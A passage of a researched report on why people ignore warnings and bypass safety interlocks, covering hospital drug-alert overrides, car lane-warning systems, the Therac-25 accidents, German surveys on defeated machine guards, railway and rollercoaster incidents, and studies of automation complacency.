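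An earlier safeguard can have the same effect as a careful operator. Suppose the careless operator's machine gets an interlock that prevents nine in ten of the hazardous cases. The predictive value of the later warning drops from 16% to 1.9%, although the detector is unchanged. Before the interlock was added, an operator who heeded every warning would have let through 0.5 hazards per 1,000 cases, the 5% of hazards that the detector missed. Afterward, an operator who has stopped heeding warnings lets through 1 per 1,000, so adding the interlock has doubled the harm.

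This example is rather extreme, since the interlock still reduces harm if the operator heeds just over half of the warnings. But it shows how k in the break-even condition, the factor by which people's reactions worsen the remaining risk, could reach 20 without anyone becoming reckless.

### Where "49% to 96%" comes from

Most field data on ignored warnings comes from hospital prescribing software. When a doctor enters an order, the software checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs and other information, and interrupts with an alert if it finds a problem. Articles often say that doctors override 49% to 96% of these alerts. Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) still quote this range in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*.

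It comes from a 2006 literature review by Heleen van der Sijs and three colleagues, which she reprinted in her doctoral thesis, van der Sijs (2009), *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. She had led the introduction of prescribing software at a university hospital in Rotterdam, where doctors complained about useless alerts and admitted they often overrode them without reading them.

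Only nine of the review's 17 publications gave override figures. The two ends of the range, 49% and 96%, come from separate Boston studies, each about one type of alert, so neither is a hospital's overall override rate. The 49% is the override rate for alerts about definite drug allergies at the start of a five-year study in a teaching hospital, where it rose to 73% by the end. The 96% is the rate for alerts about drug interactions of medium seriousness in primary care.

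The range also leaves out lower figures from the review's table. Doctors at a teaching hospital in Birmingham overrode only 27% of the most serious overdose alerts, which the reviewers mention as an exception. Doctors in Montreal overrode 35% of interaction alerts, though the reviewers suspected this figure was low because the study counted some interactions in another category.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. This range is similar to the older one, but the two reviews share only two studies. High override rates have persisted. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, reports 323 alerts for every 100 drugs that doctors ordered for inpatients. Staff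 overrode 95% of all inpatient and outpatient alerts.

### Alerts that add information

Override rates can be much lower when an alert contains something the doctor doesn't know. Massmann and colleagues studied alerts about patients who have a higher risk of side effects from certain painkillers, such as ibuprofen, because their genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians at Sanford Health, an American hospital group, overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts, or 37%.

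That average covers large differences between patients. Clinicians overrode about 4% of the alerts for patients with no earlier prescription for this kind of painkiller, 60% for patients who had one, and about 75% when the last prescription was less than 409 days old. The genetic risk was the same, but a clinician may reasonably think that a patient who has taken the drug for a year without trouble can go on taking it. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* reports the same pattern for interaction alerts, which clinicians were far less likely to accept if the patient had received the drug before.

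The 4% probably overstates the alert's success somewhat. The alert's default setting removed the painkiller from the order, and Massmann and colleagues counted removal as acceptance even when the clinician prescribed nothing in its place. This was by far the most common response for first-time patients. The study also measured what clinicians ordered, not whether fewer patients had side effects.

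In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) found that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023. Fewer than 10% of the alerts involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest involved a related drug. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, usually after somebody had recorded the allergy.

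Good judgment alone may not explain why the doctors ignored these alerts, because they also overrode 98.8% of the alerts for patients with no record of having received the drug. They overrode 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was not. Physicians told the researchers informally that they could often predict a false alert and would pick a meaningless reason to get past it. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that this habit may explain much of the override rate.

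The difference in override rates between kinds of alert is more informative than the overall rate. Clinicians at Sanford responded very differently to alerts for new and familiar drugs, so they were evidently considering what the alerts said. At Alabama, the override rate hardly changed with the level of danger, as would be expected if clinicians dismissed alerts out of habit.

### Were the overrides mistakes?

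Researchers usually judge whether an override was appropriate by asking pharmacists or physicians to compare it with guidelines and the patient's record. In one study that van der Sijs and her colleagues reviewed, the judges agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that judges approved of only 68% of overrides of interaction alerts (338 of 496) in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Many of the overrides they rejected exposed patients to a sharp fall in blood pressure or to heart damage. But the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode the most, so the result may not describe typical doctors.

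Poly and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies, and from 0% to 95% for drug interactions alone. These ranges are too wide to support a general claim about doctors' judgement. Each research team also developed its own criteria, so some of the variation may come from differences in how the teams judged overrides.

There is less evidence about harm. Van der Sijs and her colleagues found three studies that reported adverse events after overrides, at rates of 2.3%, 2.5% and 6%. Most of these events would have happened anyway. Of the two studies that checked whether the events were preventable, one found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides and the other found none. At a hospital with 100,000 overrides a year, a rate of 0.8% would mean 800 preventable injuries, though there is no particular reason to expect the same rate elsewhere.

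Poly and colleagues are more worried. Only five of their 23 studies evaluated harm, and they list all five as finding that inappropriate overrides led to more of it. One of the five is the Boston allergy study. According to the earlier review, none of the adverse events in that study were preventable, so the two groups of reviewers seem to interpret it differently. Masud and colleagues cite research that found a sixfold increase in the risk of adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides. The definition of "inappropriate" almost guarantees some increase, because judges apply the term when they think the danger was real, and harm is more likely in those cases.

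Habitually overriding alerts can lead to harm. Fierce Healthcare's *Study* describes a two-year-old boy with a recorded allergy to sulfonamide antibiotics. Staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts while giving him other drugs. They became so used to overriding alerts that they continued an inappropriate medication when a new allergy alert appeared. The confusion contributed to his deterioration, and he later died.

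### An alert that doctors overrode and that still worked

A trial at 15 American primary care clinics tested whether patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure did better with an alert than without it. Override rates and expert judgements cannot show this. The researchers randomly divided the doctors into two groups. One group got an alert recommending a drug and a blood test. For the other group, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but did not display it.

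Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, examined how the first group responded. The alert appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times, or about 60%, and postponed it in another 15% of cases. Even when they accepted a recommended order, they usually cancelled it or left it unsigned.

Yet patients' blood pressure improved more in the group whose doctors saw the alert. Those doctors also gave a recommended treatment more often, 49.9% of the time compared with 34.6% in the other group. Samal and colleagues infer that many of them dismissed the alert and ordered the treatment later in the visit. The most common reason doctors gave for overriding the alert was that they planned to measure the blood pressure again, which is sensible before prescribing.

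The alert appeared too early, when the doctor opened the patient's record and often before the two had spoken, and the doctor could not continue without responding. One doctor typed, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (a BPA is this kind of alert). In four cases, a doctor also appears to have ordered a drug by mistake, and one patient noticed an unfamiliar drug on the visit summary. Those errors count against the alert because it appeared with the recommended order already ticked.

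This trial is much better evidence than an override rate, but it tested only one alert. Van der Sijs also cites an American hospital where computerised prescribing cut unintercepted serious medication errors by 86%. That reduction came from the whole system, including staff no longer having to read doctors' handwriting, and took four and a half years of measurement and adjustment.

### Cutting and ranking alerts

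If false and repetitive alerts cause the trouble, hospitals should remove them, and a small number of alerts often causes most of it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 types of alert at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, excluding drug interaction and allergy alerts. Interruptive alerts appeared 3.7 million times in the first half of 2023, and 11 types produced nearly half of the overrides.

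The most frequent alert, which appeared about 303,000 times, reminded physicians that nobody had verified which drugs the patient took at home. Staff dismissed it 99% of the time. Pharmacists and physicians shared this task, and the alert appeared if a physician opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished. Nurses dismissed an alert about suicidal thoughts 98% of the time. It responded to old diagnoses, such as depression, instead of the reason for the current admission. Several other alerts existed to satisfy regulators, which makes them hard to remove however often staff ignore them.

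The best test of cutting alerts was a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, reported in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts* (2024). The software warned doctors only about drug combinations that were high-risk in intensive care. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, the trial included 9,887 patients, and doctors gave 12% to 14% fewer high-risk combinations. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff monitored more of the remaining combinations properly.

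The trial supports selective alerts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the rest. Only five of the nine units had been using interaction alerts beforehand. The trial introduced them in the other four, so the overall result mixes the benefit of cutting alerts with the benefit of adding good ones.

Ranking alerts by seriousness has had mixed results. The Birmingham doctors overrode 53% of the milder overdose alerts but only 27% of the serious ones, so they apparently noticed the difference. In the Boston primary care study, doctors overrode 89% of the most serious interaction alerts, 96% of the middle group and 85% of the least serious. When van der Sijs's hospital added each alert's seriousness to its text, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. That might be an improvement if the additional overrides were all of minor alerts.

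Switching off unpopular alerts for everyone is hard because an alert that a cardiologist finds obvious may be useful to a surgeon. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, asked doctors and pharmacists at the hospital which of 24 frequently overridden alerts it could safely turn off. The difficulty was that doctors differed in what they knew about drugs, and departments differed in what they routinely monitored.

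Masud and colleagues propose a more targeted cut, removing allergy alerts for drugs the patient has already tolerated. This could eliminate 52% to 70% of the alerts at their hospital. At the upper end, the average would fall from about 11 alerts per patient to about three. But doctors there currently also override 98.8% of the alerts that would remain. The cut would protect patients only if doctors started reading alerts again, and nobody has shown how long it takes them to break the habit of overriding.

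### Drivers who switch warnings off

A driver who finds a warning annoying can often turn it off permanently, which is a bypass and not just an override. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, measures this by checking which systems are on when cars come to dealerships for service. The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017) describes two early IIHS studies. In the first, only a third of 184 Hondas had lane departure warning on, but all except one had forward collision warning on. In the second, which covered 938 vehicles from nine manufacturers, 51% had the lane system on, compared with 93% for front crash prevention and 90% for driver-monitoring alerts.

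Operators probably dismiss warnings because the warnings often sound when nothing is wrong. According to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, a lane alert can go off fairly frequently in ordinary driving with no imminent danger. Beeps also seemed to annoy people more than vibrations in the seat or steering wheel.

Drivers now leave the lane systems on much more often. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* reports that they were on in 87% of the nearly 2,400 vehicles in its latest study. Front crash prevention was on in 94%, according to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Study*. The gap between the two has shrunk from 42 percentage points to 7.

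IIHS credits manufacturers with largely solving the annoyance problem, but the systems may also have become harder to turn off. In the earlier study, drivers could deactivate most lane systems with one button, but the Volvo XC90 required several steps through a menu. Its system was on in 86% of cars, about the same as today's average for all makes. Preference also only partly explains the 94% figure for collision systems, since many current cars don't let drivers disable them.

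A system that is on also doesn't help if the driver ignores it. IIHS says lane systems have not yet reduced insurance claims and police-reported crashes as much as collision warning and automatic braking have, partly because drivers have switched the lane systems off and partly because the kinds of crash they prevent are less common.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 accidents involved both routine warnings and missing interlocks. The machine treated cancer with either an electron beam or X-rays, and it produced the X-rays by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped to build two earlier models around older machines that could work safely without a computer. One of these models, the Therac-20, had interlocks and independent circuits to monitor the beam. The Therac-25 relied more on software for both functions.

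One person wrote that software over several years, according to Leveson and Turner. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

The machine often paused treatment because of minor faults. It displayed a cryptic message such as "Malfunction 54", and the operator could resume with the same settings by pressing the P key. This could happen up to 40 times a day. A pause usually meant that the patient had received too little radiation, so operators got used to pressing P and did not see the messages as signs of danger. At 40 pauses a day, a machine would pause about 10,000 times in a working year. Across the eleven machines in use, there were six known overdoses in about a year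 and a half.

The first victim was a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. She felt a "tremendous force of heat" and told the technician he had burned her, but he replied that this was not possible. The clinic's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out, and three days later the engineers answered that it could not.

In July the machine in Hamilton, Ontario, overdosed a second patient. AECL blamed a small switch, changed it and told users the machine was now safer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for additional hardware interlocks in November. In December a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip after treatment on a machine that already had the new switch. AECL wrote to the clinic in February 1986 that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although it had known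 about the one in Hamilton for seven months.

On 21 March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose. The operator had selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the setting to electrons. A software error let the machine fire the strong beam meant for X-rays without the target in place. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", and the operator pressed P, which gave the patient a second dose. AECL again said that an overdose was impossible and suggested the hospital might have an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later the machine overdosed another patient.

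This time investigators found the software error, and in May the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective. Clinics kept using it while AECL and the FDA argued over the repairs. In January 1987 a different software error led to the sixth overdose, again in Yakima. The following month, American and Canadian regulators instructed AECL to tell its customers to stop using the machine for routine treatment.

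Operators had learned from the messages to press P, and at Tyler this habit made the injury worse. But even a perfectly attentive operator couldn't have prevented the first dose, because the message appeared after the beam had fired. Hardware interlocks like the Therac-20's would probably have prevented it.

AECL also dismissed warnings, though not because of frequent false alarms. Between June 1985 and April 1986, it received five reports of possible overdoses, and all five were true. It dismissed the early ones because its engineers were confident in the design, so reducing false alarms would not have helped.

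The 1987 repairs to the Therac-25 included hardware safeguards against software errors. Thirty years later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have.

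## Why operators bypass interlocks

An operator can ignore a warning and keep working, but an interlock stops the job until she meets its conditions or bypasses it. Safety specialists in Germany estimate that, on more than a quarter of the machines they know, people have disabled safeguards for at least some tasks. They usually do it because the guard makes an ordinary task, such as clearing a jam or setting up the machine, slow or impossible.

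### A daily gain and a rare injury

Suppose a milling machine clogs with metal shavings 20 times a shift. Clearing it takes five minutes with the door interlock working and two minutes with it disabled, so a machinist who bypasses the interlock saves an hour a shift. Suppose also that one in 100,000 clearings with the interlock disabled injures somebody. The machinist works 230 shifts a year and clears the machine 4,600 times, so she can expect an injury about once every 22 years. She has a 63% chance of working for ten years without one.

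A factory with 50 such machines would have an injury about every five months. These numbers are invented, but they show why a machinist and a safety officer can disagree about the same bypass. The machinist saves an hour a day and may never see anyone hurt. The employer gains 50 machine-hours a shift, which gives supervisors a reason to ignore the bypasses.

Operators are also more likely to leave a bypass in place when the task is frequent. A machinist would have to restore the interlock after every clearing, 20 times a shift, and the machine cuts metal equally well with the interlock bypassed.

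Operators also seem to underrate the danger. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) summarises a German study of 202 cases of tampering, in which operators rated the added hazard significantly lower than inspectors did. The inspectors were probably closer to the truth, although people who work for accident insurers may overestimate how often accidents happen. Lüken and colleagues add that in many cases the person who tampered suffered no consequences and could work faster.

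### How the German matrix scores the incentive

Engineers can look for these incentives before anyone bypasses an interlock. IFA, the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, describes a method for this in *A new app* (2018). The method is also part of the international standard on interlocked guards. The assessor lists every operating mode, task and protective device on the machine. *Stop manipulation*, a sheet from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives five modes: automatic running, setup, test run, process monitoring and service.

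For each task, the assessor first checks whether the selected mode permits it and whether the operator can do it without defeating the device. If either answer is no, IFA considers the machine unsafe, whatever the other scores. The assessor then rates the operator's gain from defeating the device, such as faster work or a better view, as none, minor or substantial, and even a minor gain indicates an incentive.

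An assessment of the door interlock on a milling machine might include these invented entries:

| Task | Mode | Does the mode permit it? | Possible with the interlock working? | Gain from defeating it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting a routine part | Automatic | Yes | Yes | None |
| Clearing shavings | Service | Yes | Yes | Substantial: saves three minutes |
| Watching the first cut of a new program closely | Test run | Yes | No | Substantial: gives a clear view |

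The problem in the last row is enough to fail the machine. Telling the machinist to keep the door shut wouldn't fix it, because she can't do that part of her job that way. The problem in the second row is milder, but it comes up 20 times a shift.

The method depends on the judgement of whoever fills in the table, so IFA recommends that people familiar with operating the machine do it. It scores only the benefit of bypassing, not how likely a bypass is or how serious the consequences could be. Its main strength is that a manufacturer can use it while the machine is still being designed.

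### The German surveys

DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated on average that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines: 17.2% only for certain tasks and 10% permanently.

Among the respondents, 45.4% thought that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors, compared with 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for light barriers, two-hand controls and similar devices. DGUV explains that workers generally find these devices less of a hindrance. A light barrier, for instance, stops the machine when someone reaches through the beam, but there is no door to open or to block the view.

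Respondents most often named fault clearance as an occasion for defeating safeguards (63.3%), followed by setup and adjustment (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). In these jobs, the operator often has to watch the machine closely as it moves.

About half of the respondents (50.7%) reported that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. DGUV classifies their companies as tolerating the practice at least sometimes. In these companies, an estimated 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% in companies where superiors did not tolerate it. Respondents in the tolerant companies were also about twice as likely to know of an accident caused by defeating safeguards (36.8% compared with 17.9%).

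DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* calls the correlation between tolerance and accidents statistically significant, but it may not show that tolerance causes accidents. Superiors are more likely to notice bypassing where it is more common, and an accident can also reveal it to them. Company size matters too, since estimates of bypassing were higher in firms with fewer than 50 employees than in large ones (37.1% of machines compared with 23.1%), and managers in the smaller firms were more likely to know about it. Still, a supervisor's attitude probably makes some difference to a practice that saves time every day.

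The survey collected only opinions, from people who answered advertisements or came across it at trade fairs, at seminars and in journals. Its report also contains at least one mistake. According to the report, 18.6% of respondents found defeating safeguards tolerable in some circumstances, and all of them worked in small firms, but small firms supplied only 14% of the sample.

The full report of the 2006 study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues), gives a higher estimate. Safety specialists who filled in its 940 general questionnaires thought that people had tampered with 37% of protective devices, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. The fall from 37% to 27.2% suggests progress, and 57.3% of the later respondents believed that tampering had declined over the previous decade.

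However, the 2006 figure is a share of devices in metalworking companies, while the later one is a share of machines in all industries. The closest match in the later survey is the wood and metal sector, where the estimate was 39.6% of machines. Defeating may have become less common even though the percentages are similar, because a machine usually has several devices. If each machine had three, and people defeated 37% of devices independently, 75% of machines would have at least one defeated device, and 39.6% would be a large improvement. If people tend to defeat all the devices on the same few machines, it would be little or no improvement. The surveys don't show which is the case.

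### What British machinists said

In British research on computer-controlled machine tools, managers and operatives called defeating interlocks the norm. HSE links the practice to similar tasks, namely setting up the machine, proving a new program, removing shavings and smoothing rough edges. Participants accepted that interlocks were necessary for safety but found some guards impractical because they couldn't see the work through them or because the part was an unusual shape. Some suspected that guards were there to protect the manufacturer from legal trouble.

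HSE groups the influences on operatives into predisposing, enabling and reinforcing ones. Roughly, predisposing influences incline someone to bypass a guard, enabling ones make it possible, and reinforcing ones reward it afterwards. A poor view through the guard would be predisposing, and finishing the job sooner would be reinforcing. The research was small and qualitative, and HSE warns that it may not represent the rest of the British engineering industry, so it is more useful for explaining why people bypass guards than for estimating how many do.

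### Whether more interlocks lead to more bypassing

There is much less evidence on whether a second or third interlock makes people more likely to bypass the first. Lüken and colleagues write that using several protective devices on one machine noticeably reduces the space for working and encourages tampering.

This is the plainest statement of the rival claim about stacked safeguards, and it comes from people who had studied hundreds of cases, but they give no figures for it. Somebody had tampered with a safeguard in all 202 of the cases they analysed in detail, so we can't tell from them whether machines with many devices fare worse than machines with few. A fair comparison would need machines that do the same work with different numbers of devices.

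In *Interlocking isolation valves*, Brazier (2017) argues for fewer interlocks in chemical plants. These plants often use trapped keys, where operating one valve releases the key for the next, so staff have to work in the right order. Some systems for opening a pipeline's cleaning hatch have more than 20 keys and 50 interlocked steps. One operator told Brazier that interlocks worked if everything was perfect, but "most of the time they are a complete nightmare".

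Brazier explains how an interlock can create the need for its own bypass. A pressure vessel may have two relief valves, with interlocks to ensure that at least one is always connected. This is sensible in normal operation, but the interlocks also prevent staff from isolating the whole vessel for maintenance, so the plant needs a master key. People can then use that key outside maintenance too. Each additional interlock gives designers another chance to overlook a legitimate task that it would block.

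He also compares ways of interlocking a vessel that a technician has to open. She must first close two valves, open a vent to release the pressure, and watch the vent to check that the valves aren't leaking. He puts the chance of a mistake at 1.1% with no interlocks, 1% with an interlock on the vent alone, and 10% with interlocks on all three valves. The last figure is high because he assumes that a technician busy following keys will stop thinking and forget to watch the vent.

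Brazier says these numbers have no scientific basis, and the tenfold increase comes entirely from his assumption about attention. The comparison also treats different mistakes as equal, although he acknowledges that failing to watch the vent causes a release only if a valve leaks. His argument about master keys is stronger because it depends on the fact that the interlocks forbid necessary maintenance, not on a guess about how attentive people are.

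### Locked medicine cabinets

Hospitals' locked, computerised medicine cabinets normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has verified the prescription. Nurses can override this step in an emergency because patients can't always wait. In *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing* (2025), Jung, Walsh and colleagues reviewed 54 papers on these cabinets and found frequent concern that nurses used the override when there was no emergency.

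Paterson and colleagues measured how often overrides were unnecessary in an American emergency department. They compared when each patient received a drug obtained by override with when the pharmacist verified the prescription. About 27% of the overrides were unnecessary, because the pharmacist verified the prescription soon enough for the patient to have received the drug at the same time anyway.

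This test can overstate how many overrides were necessary, since getting a drug to a patient sooner doesn't prove that the patient needed it sooner. But an override that turns out to be unnecessary may still have been a reasonable decision, because a nurse at the cabinet doesn't know how long the pharmacist will take. Other papers in the review attribute overrides to queues at the cabinets and confusion about which overrides the hospital allowed. Faster verification and clearer rules would reduce these pressures without removing the override.

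Overrides can be dangerous, however. Jung and colleagues describe a case in which someone meant to take Versed, a sedative, from an automated dispensing cabinet but used the override to take out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, and the patient died. One proposed remedy is to keep paralysing drugs out of these cabinets.

Despite the overrides, the cabinets often prevent mistakes. In an Australian emergency department, errors in selecting and preparing drugs fell from 1.96% to 0.69% after the hospital installed the cabinets. This before-and-after comparison measured errors, which override rates don't, but something else may have contributed to the drop.

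### Wootton Bassett

A railway incident in England on 7 March 2015 shows how one bypass can remove more than one safeguard. According to RAIB's official investigation, *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), the steam locomotive Tangmere was pulling 13 coaches when it ran past a red signal and stopped across a high-speed junction. A passenger train had cleared the junction 44 seconds before Tangmere passed the signal, and nobody was hurt.

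Tangmere dated from 1947 but had two modern protection systems. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn when the train approaches a signal that requires it to slow down or stop, and at some speed restrictions. If the driver doesn't press a button within 2.7 seconds, the system applies the brakes. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. On Tangmere, isolating AWS also stopped TPWS from applying the brakes. The crew could easily miss this, because both systems otherwise appeared to work normally.

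The train was travelling at 59 mph when the horn sounded for a speed restriction. The driver took 4.1 seconds to respond, so the brakes came on. The rules required him to stop and call the signaller. Instead he indicated to the fireman that the brakes had come on, expecting him to isolate AWS, which the fireman did. The brakes released about 12 seconds after coming on.

During those 12 seconds the horn sounded again, this time because the next signal was yellow, which meant the one after it was red. The driver pressed the button within half a second, but he thought there had been only one warning, for the speed restriction. He never saw the yellow signal because he was concentrating on releasing the brakes. A misplaced speed sign may have added to the confusion.

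TPWS then detected the train at 53 mph, above its 45 mph limit at that point, but it could no longer apply the brakes. The driver was probably at most 230 metres from the red signal when he saw it and braked, and the train stopped about 550 metres past the signal.

The train nominally had three protections against passing a red signal: a driver watching the signals, the Automatic Warning System (AWS), and the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). A single bypass disabled the automatic braking of both AWS and TPWS, and performing it distracted the driver from the signal.

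Crews had already isolated AWS twice that day, while moving the locomotive at walking pace in a depot. RAIB concluded that isolating it had almost certainly become accepted practice among some crews on Tangmere. This was probably because drivers didn't always notice the warnings, given how the equipment was installed, and because they were anxious to avoid delays. If a driver missed a warning, the brakes stayed on for at least 59 seconds after the driver pressed the button.

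Tangmere also had safeguards against isolation, but they were no more effective. An examiner said he had sealed the isolating device before the journey, but both firemen said there was no seal when they used it. The data recorder's channel for detecting isolation wasn't working. Britain's rail regulator banned the operator from the main line in February 2016 because of continuing safety concerns and lifted the ban in late March, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *RAIB demands West Coast Railway safety review after Wootton Bassett SPAD* (2016).

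### The Smiler

Engineers on the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the English theme park Alton Towers, overrode a safeguard because they wrongly thought it was faulty. On 2 June 2015, a test carriage failed to complete the circuit and stopped in a dip in the track, where supervising staff could not see it. CMS's *Major theme park operator fined £5 million over ‘Smiler’ ride collision* explains that the computer stopped the ride and the engineers overrode the stop. A carriage full of passengers then hit the test carriage.

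The Smiler crash at Alton Towers injured 16 people, and two young women needed leg amputations. According to HSE's statement in Wired-Gov's *Alton Towers’ owners fined £5million over Smiler crash* (2016), investigators found nothing wrong with the ride itself, including the control system that prevents collisions. The court heard that the engineers had overridden that system without knowing enough to ensure that this was safe.

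A correct stop looks the same as a false alarm to someone who can't see the carriage. CMS's *Alton Towers owner pleads guilty to Smiler incident* reports that HSE's barrister also told the court that staff had no system to follow when a carriage stopped on the track. So the engineers could override the stop without a reliable way to find out whether they should.

An operator at a Formosa Plastics plant made a similar mistake in 2004. According to Brazier, the operator went to the wrong reactor, found that an interlock was keeping its drain valve shut, and assumed that the control sequence had a problem. He forced the valve open, and the resulting explosion killed five workers.

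Alton Towers responded to the collision by adding safeguards. HSM's *Alton Towers crash* (2015) reports that a senior member of staff would have to authorise any manual override. Leisure Opportunities adds that the park planned more cameras, staff inspections and training. The cameras seem the most useful, since a senior member of staff who can't see the track may make the same mistake as the engineers. If the engineers had clearly seen the stationary carriage, they would have had little reason to doubt the computer.

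### Designing machines that people don't need to bypass

German safety bodies recommend removing the reason for bypassing a safeguard before trying to make the bypass harder. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) sets out three principles for manufacturers: give operators little incentive to defeat the safeguards, make defeating them difficult, and build controls that detect it. Management commitment matters too, but operators can't both follow the rules and do their job if the machine makes the two incompatible.

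Removing the incentive to bypass an interlock means providing safe modes for setup, fault clearance and repair. For example, a setup mode might let a machinist run the cutter slowly with the door open, only while she holds down a button, so that she can watch the first cut of a new program without disabling the interlock. The aim, according to a practical guide from DGUV, is to make every step safe without the protective devices hindering the work.

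The evidence that this works is mostly indirect. The survey's low figure for light barriers and two-hand controls fits the theory, because these devices interfere less with the work. The theory also fits the finding that large firms had fewer machines with defeated safeguards. Respondents reported that 65.2% of large firms considered the risk of defeating when they bought machines, compared with 34% of small ones. But large firms also differ in training, supervision and the age of their equipment. A convincing test would be to add safe setup modes to some of a factory's machines and not others, then count both bypasses and injuries.

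KANBrief reports that people defeat safeguards even on machines with safe solutions, generally because those solutions limit what they can see or how fast they can work. Irwin Mitchell's *Engineering firms warned about interlocking guards* describes a British company that ran a machine without its interlocked guards until it flung out pieces of metal. The guards would have prevented the ejection by limiting the machine to 50 revolutions per minute. A slow mode removes the incentive to bypass guards only if people can do the job at that speed.

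In the German survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat safeguards at their company, most often while installing a machine or running it for the first time. Some said these employees had explained how to do it. If a manufacturer's own staff can't get a machine running with its safeguards on, the customer's machinists will probably have the same trouble, so manufacturers could test the safeguards on their own staff.

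## Whether people take less care when another safeguard stands behind them

People can take less care because a safeguard is there, which undoes part of its benefit even if they never override or bypass it. Laboratory experiments and studies of drivers both suggest that this happens, especially when a machine does most of a job and a person only has to watch it. The safeguard usually still provides some benefit, but a weak one may provide little to begin with.

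### Complacency, risk compensation and override

Suppose a milling machine has a sensor that stops the cutter if a part comes loose. A machinist who used to look at the clamps every few minutes may stop looking because the sensor always catches the problem. This is complacency if she checks less than the remaining risk warrants. Cutting faster because a loose part seems less dangerous is risk compensation, and restarting the cutter without looking at the clamps after the sensor has stopped it is an override.

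Complacency weakens an existing layer, the machinist's own checks, so nobody notices when the sensor fails. Risk compensation produces more hazards for every layer to deal with. A rule against complacency is unlikely to help, because a machinist may not know that she has become complacent, whereas she knows when she has overridden the sensor.

### Watching a machine that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people ran a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while the computer checked the gauges for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed.

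*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure in more detail for 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. When the computer caught one, a red light came on and the computer corrected it. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a gauge had drifted and press a key.

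Everyone did twelve blocks. In the first ten, the computer was equally reliable throughout for half of the participants, catching either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions in each block. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. In the last two blocks, the computer caught nothing for anyone.

The two groups did about equally well in the first block. From the second block on, people whose computer had constant reliability caught significantly fewer of the malfunctions it missed. People whose computer alternated in reliability were catching more than 80% after the fourth block. When the computer stopped working altogether, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

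It made no difference whether the constant computer caught 14 malfunctions or 9. People seem to have relaxed because its performance was steady, even when it was poor. They steered and managed the fuel no better than the others, so they weren't neglecting the gauges to do other work well. But when watching the gauges was the only task, participants caught the computer's misses very efficiently, however reliable it was.

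The experiments don't show that people would have been better off without the computer. Suppose a person working alone catches 80% of malfunctions. A computer that catches 14 of 16 misses only 12.5%, so adding it helps even if the person stops checking the gauges. A computer that catches 9 of 16 misses about 44%, and the person then has to catch at least 54% of those to match working alone. Participants relaxed equally with both computers, but their complacency could cancel the benefit of only the less reliable one.

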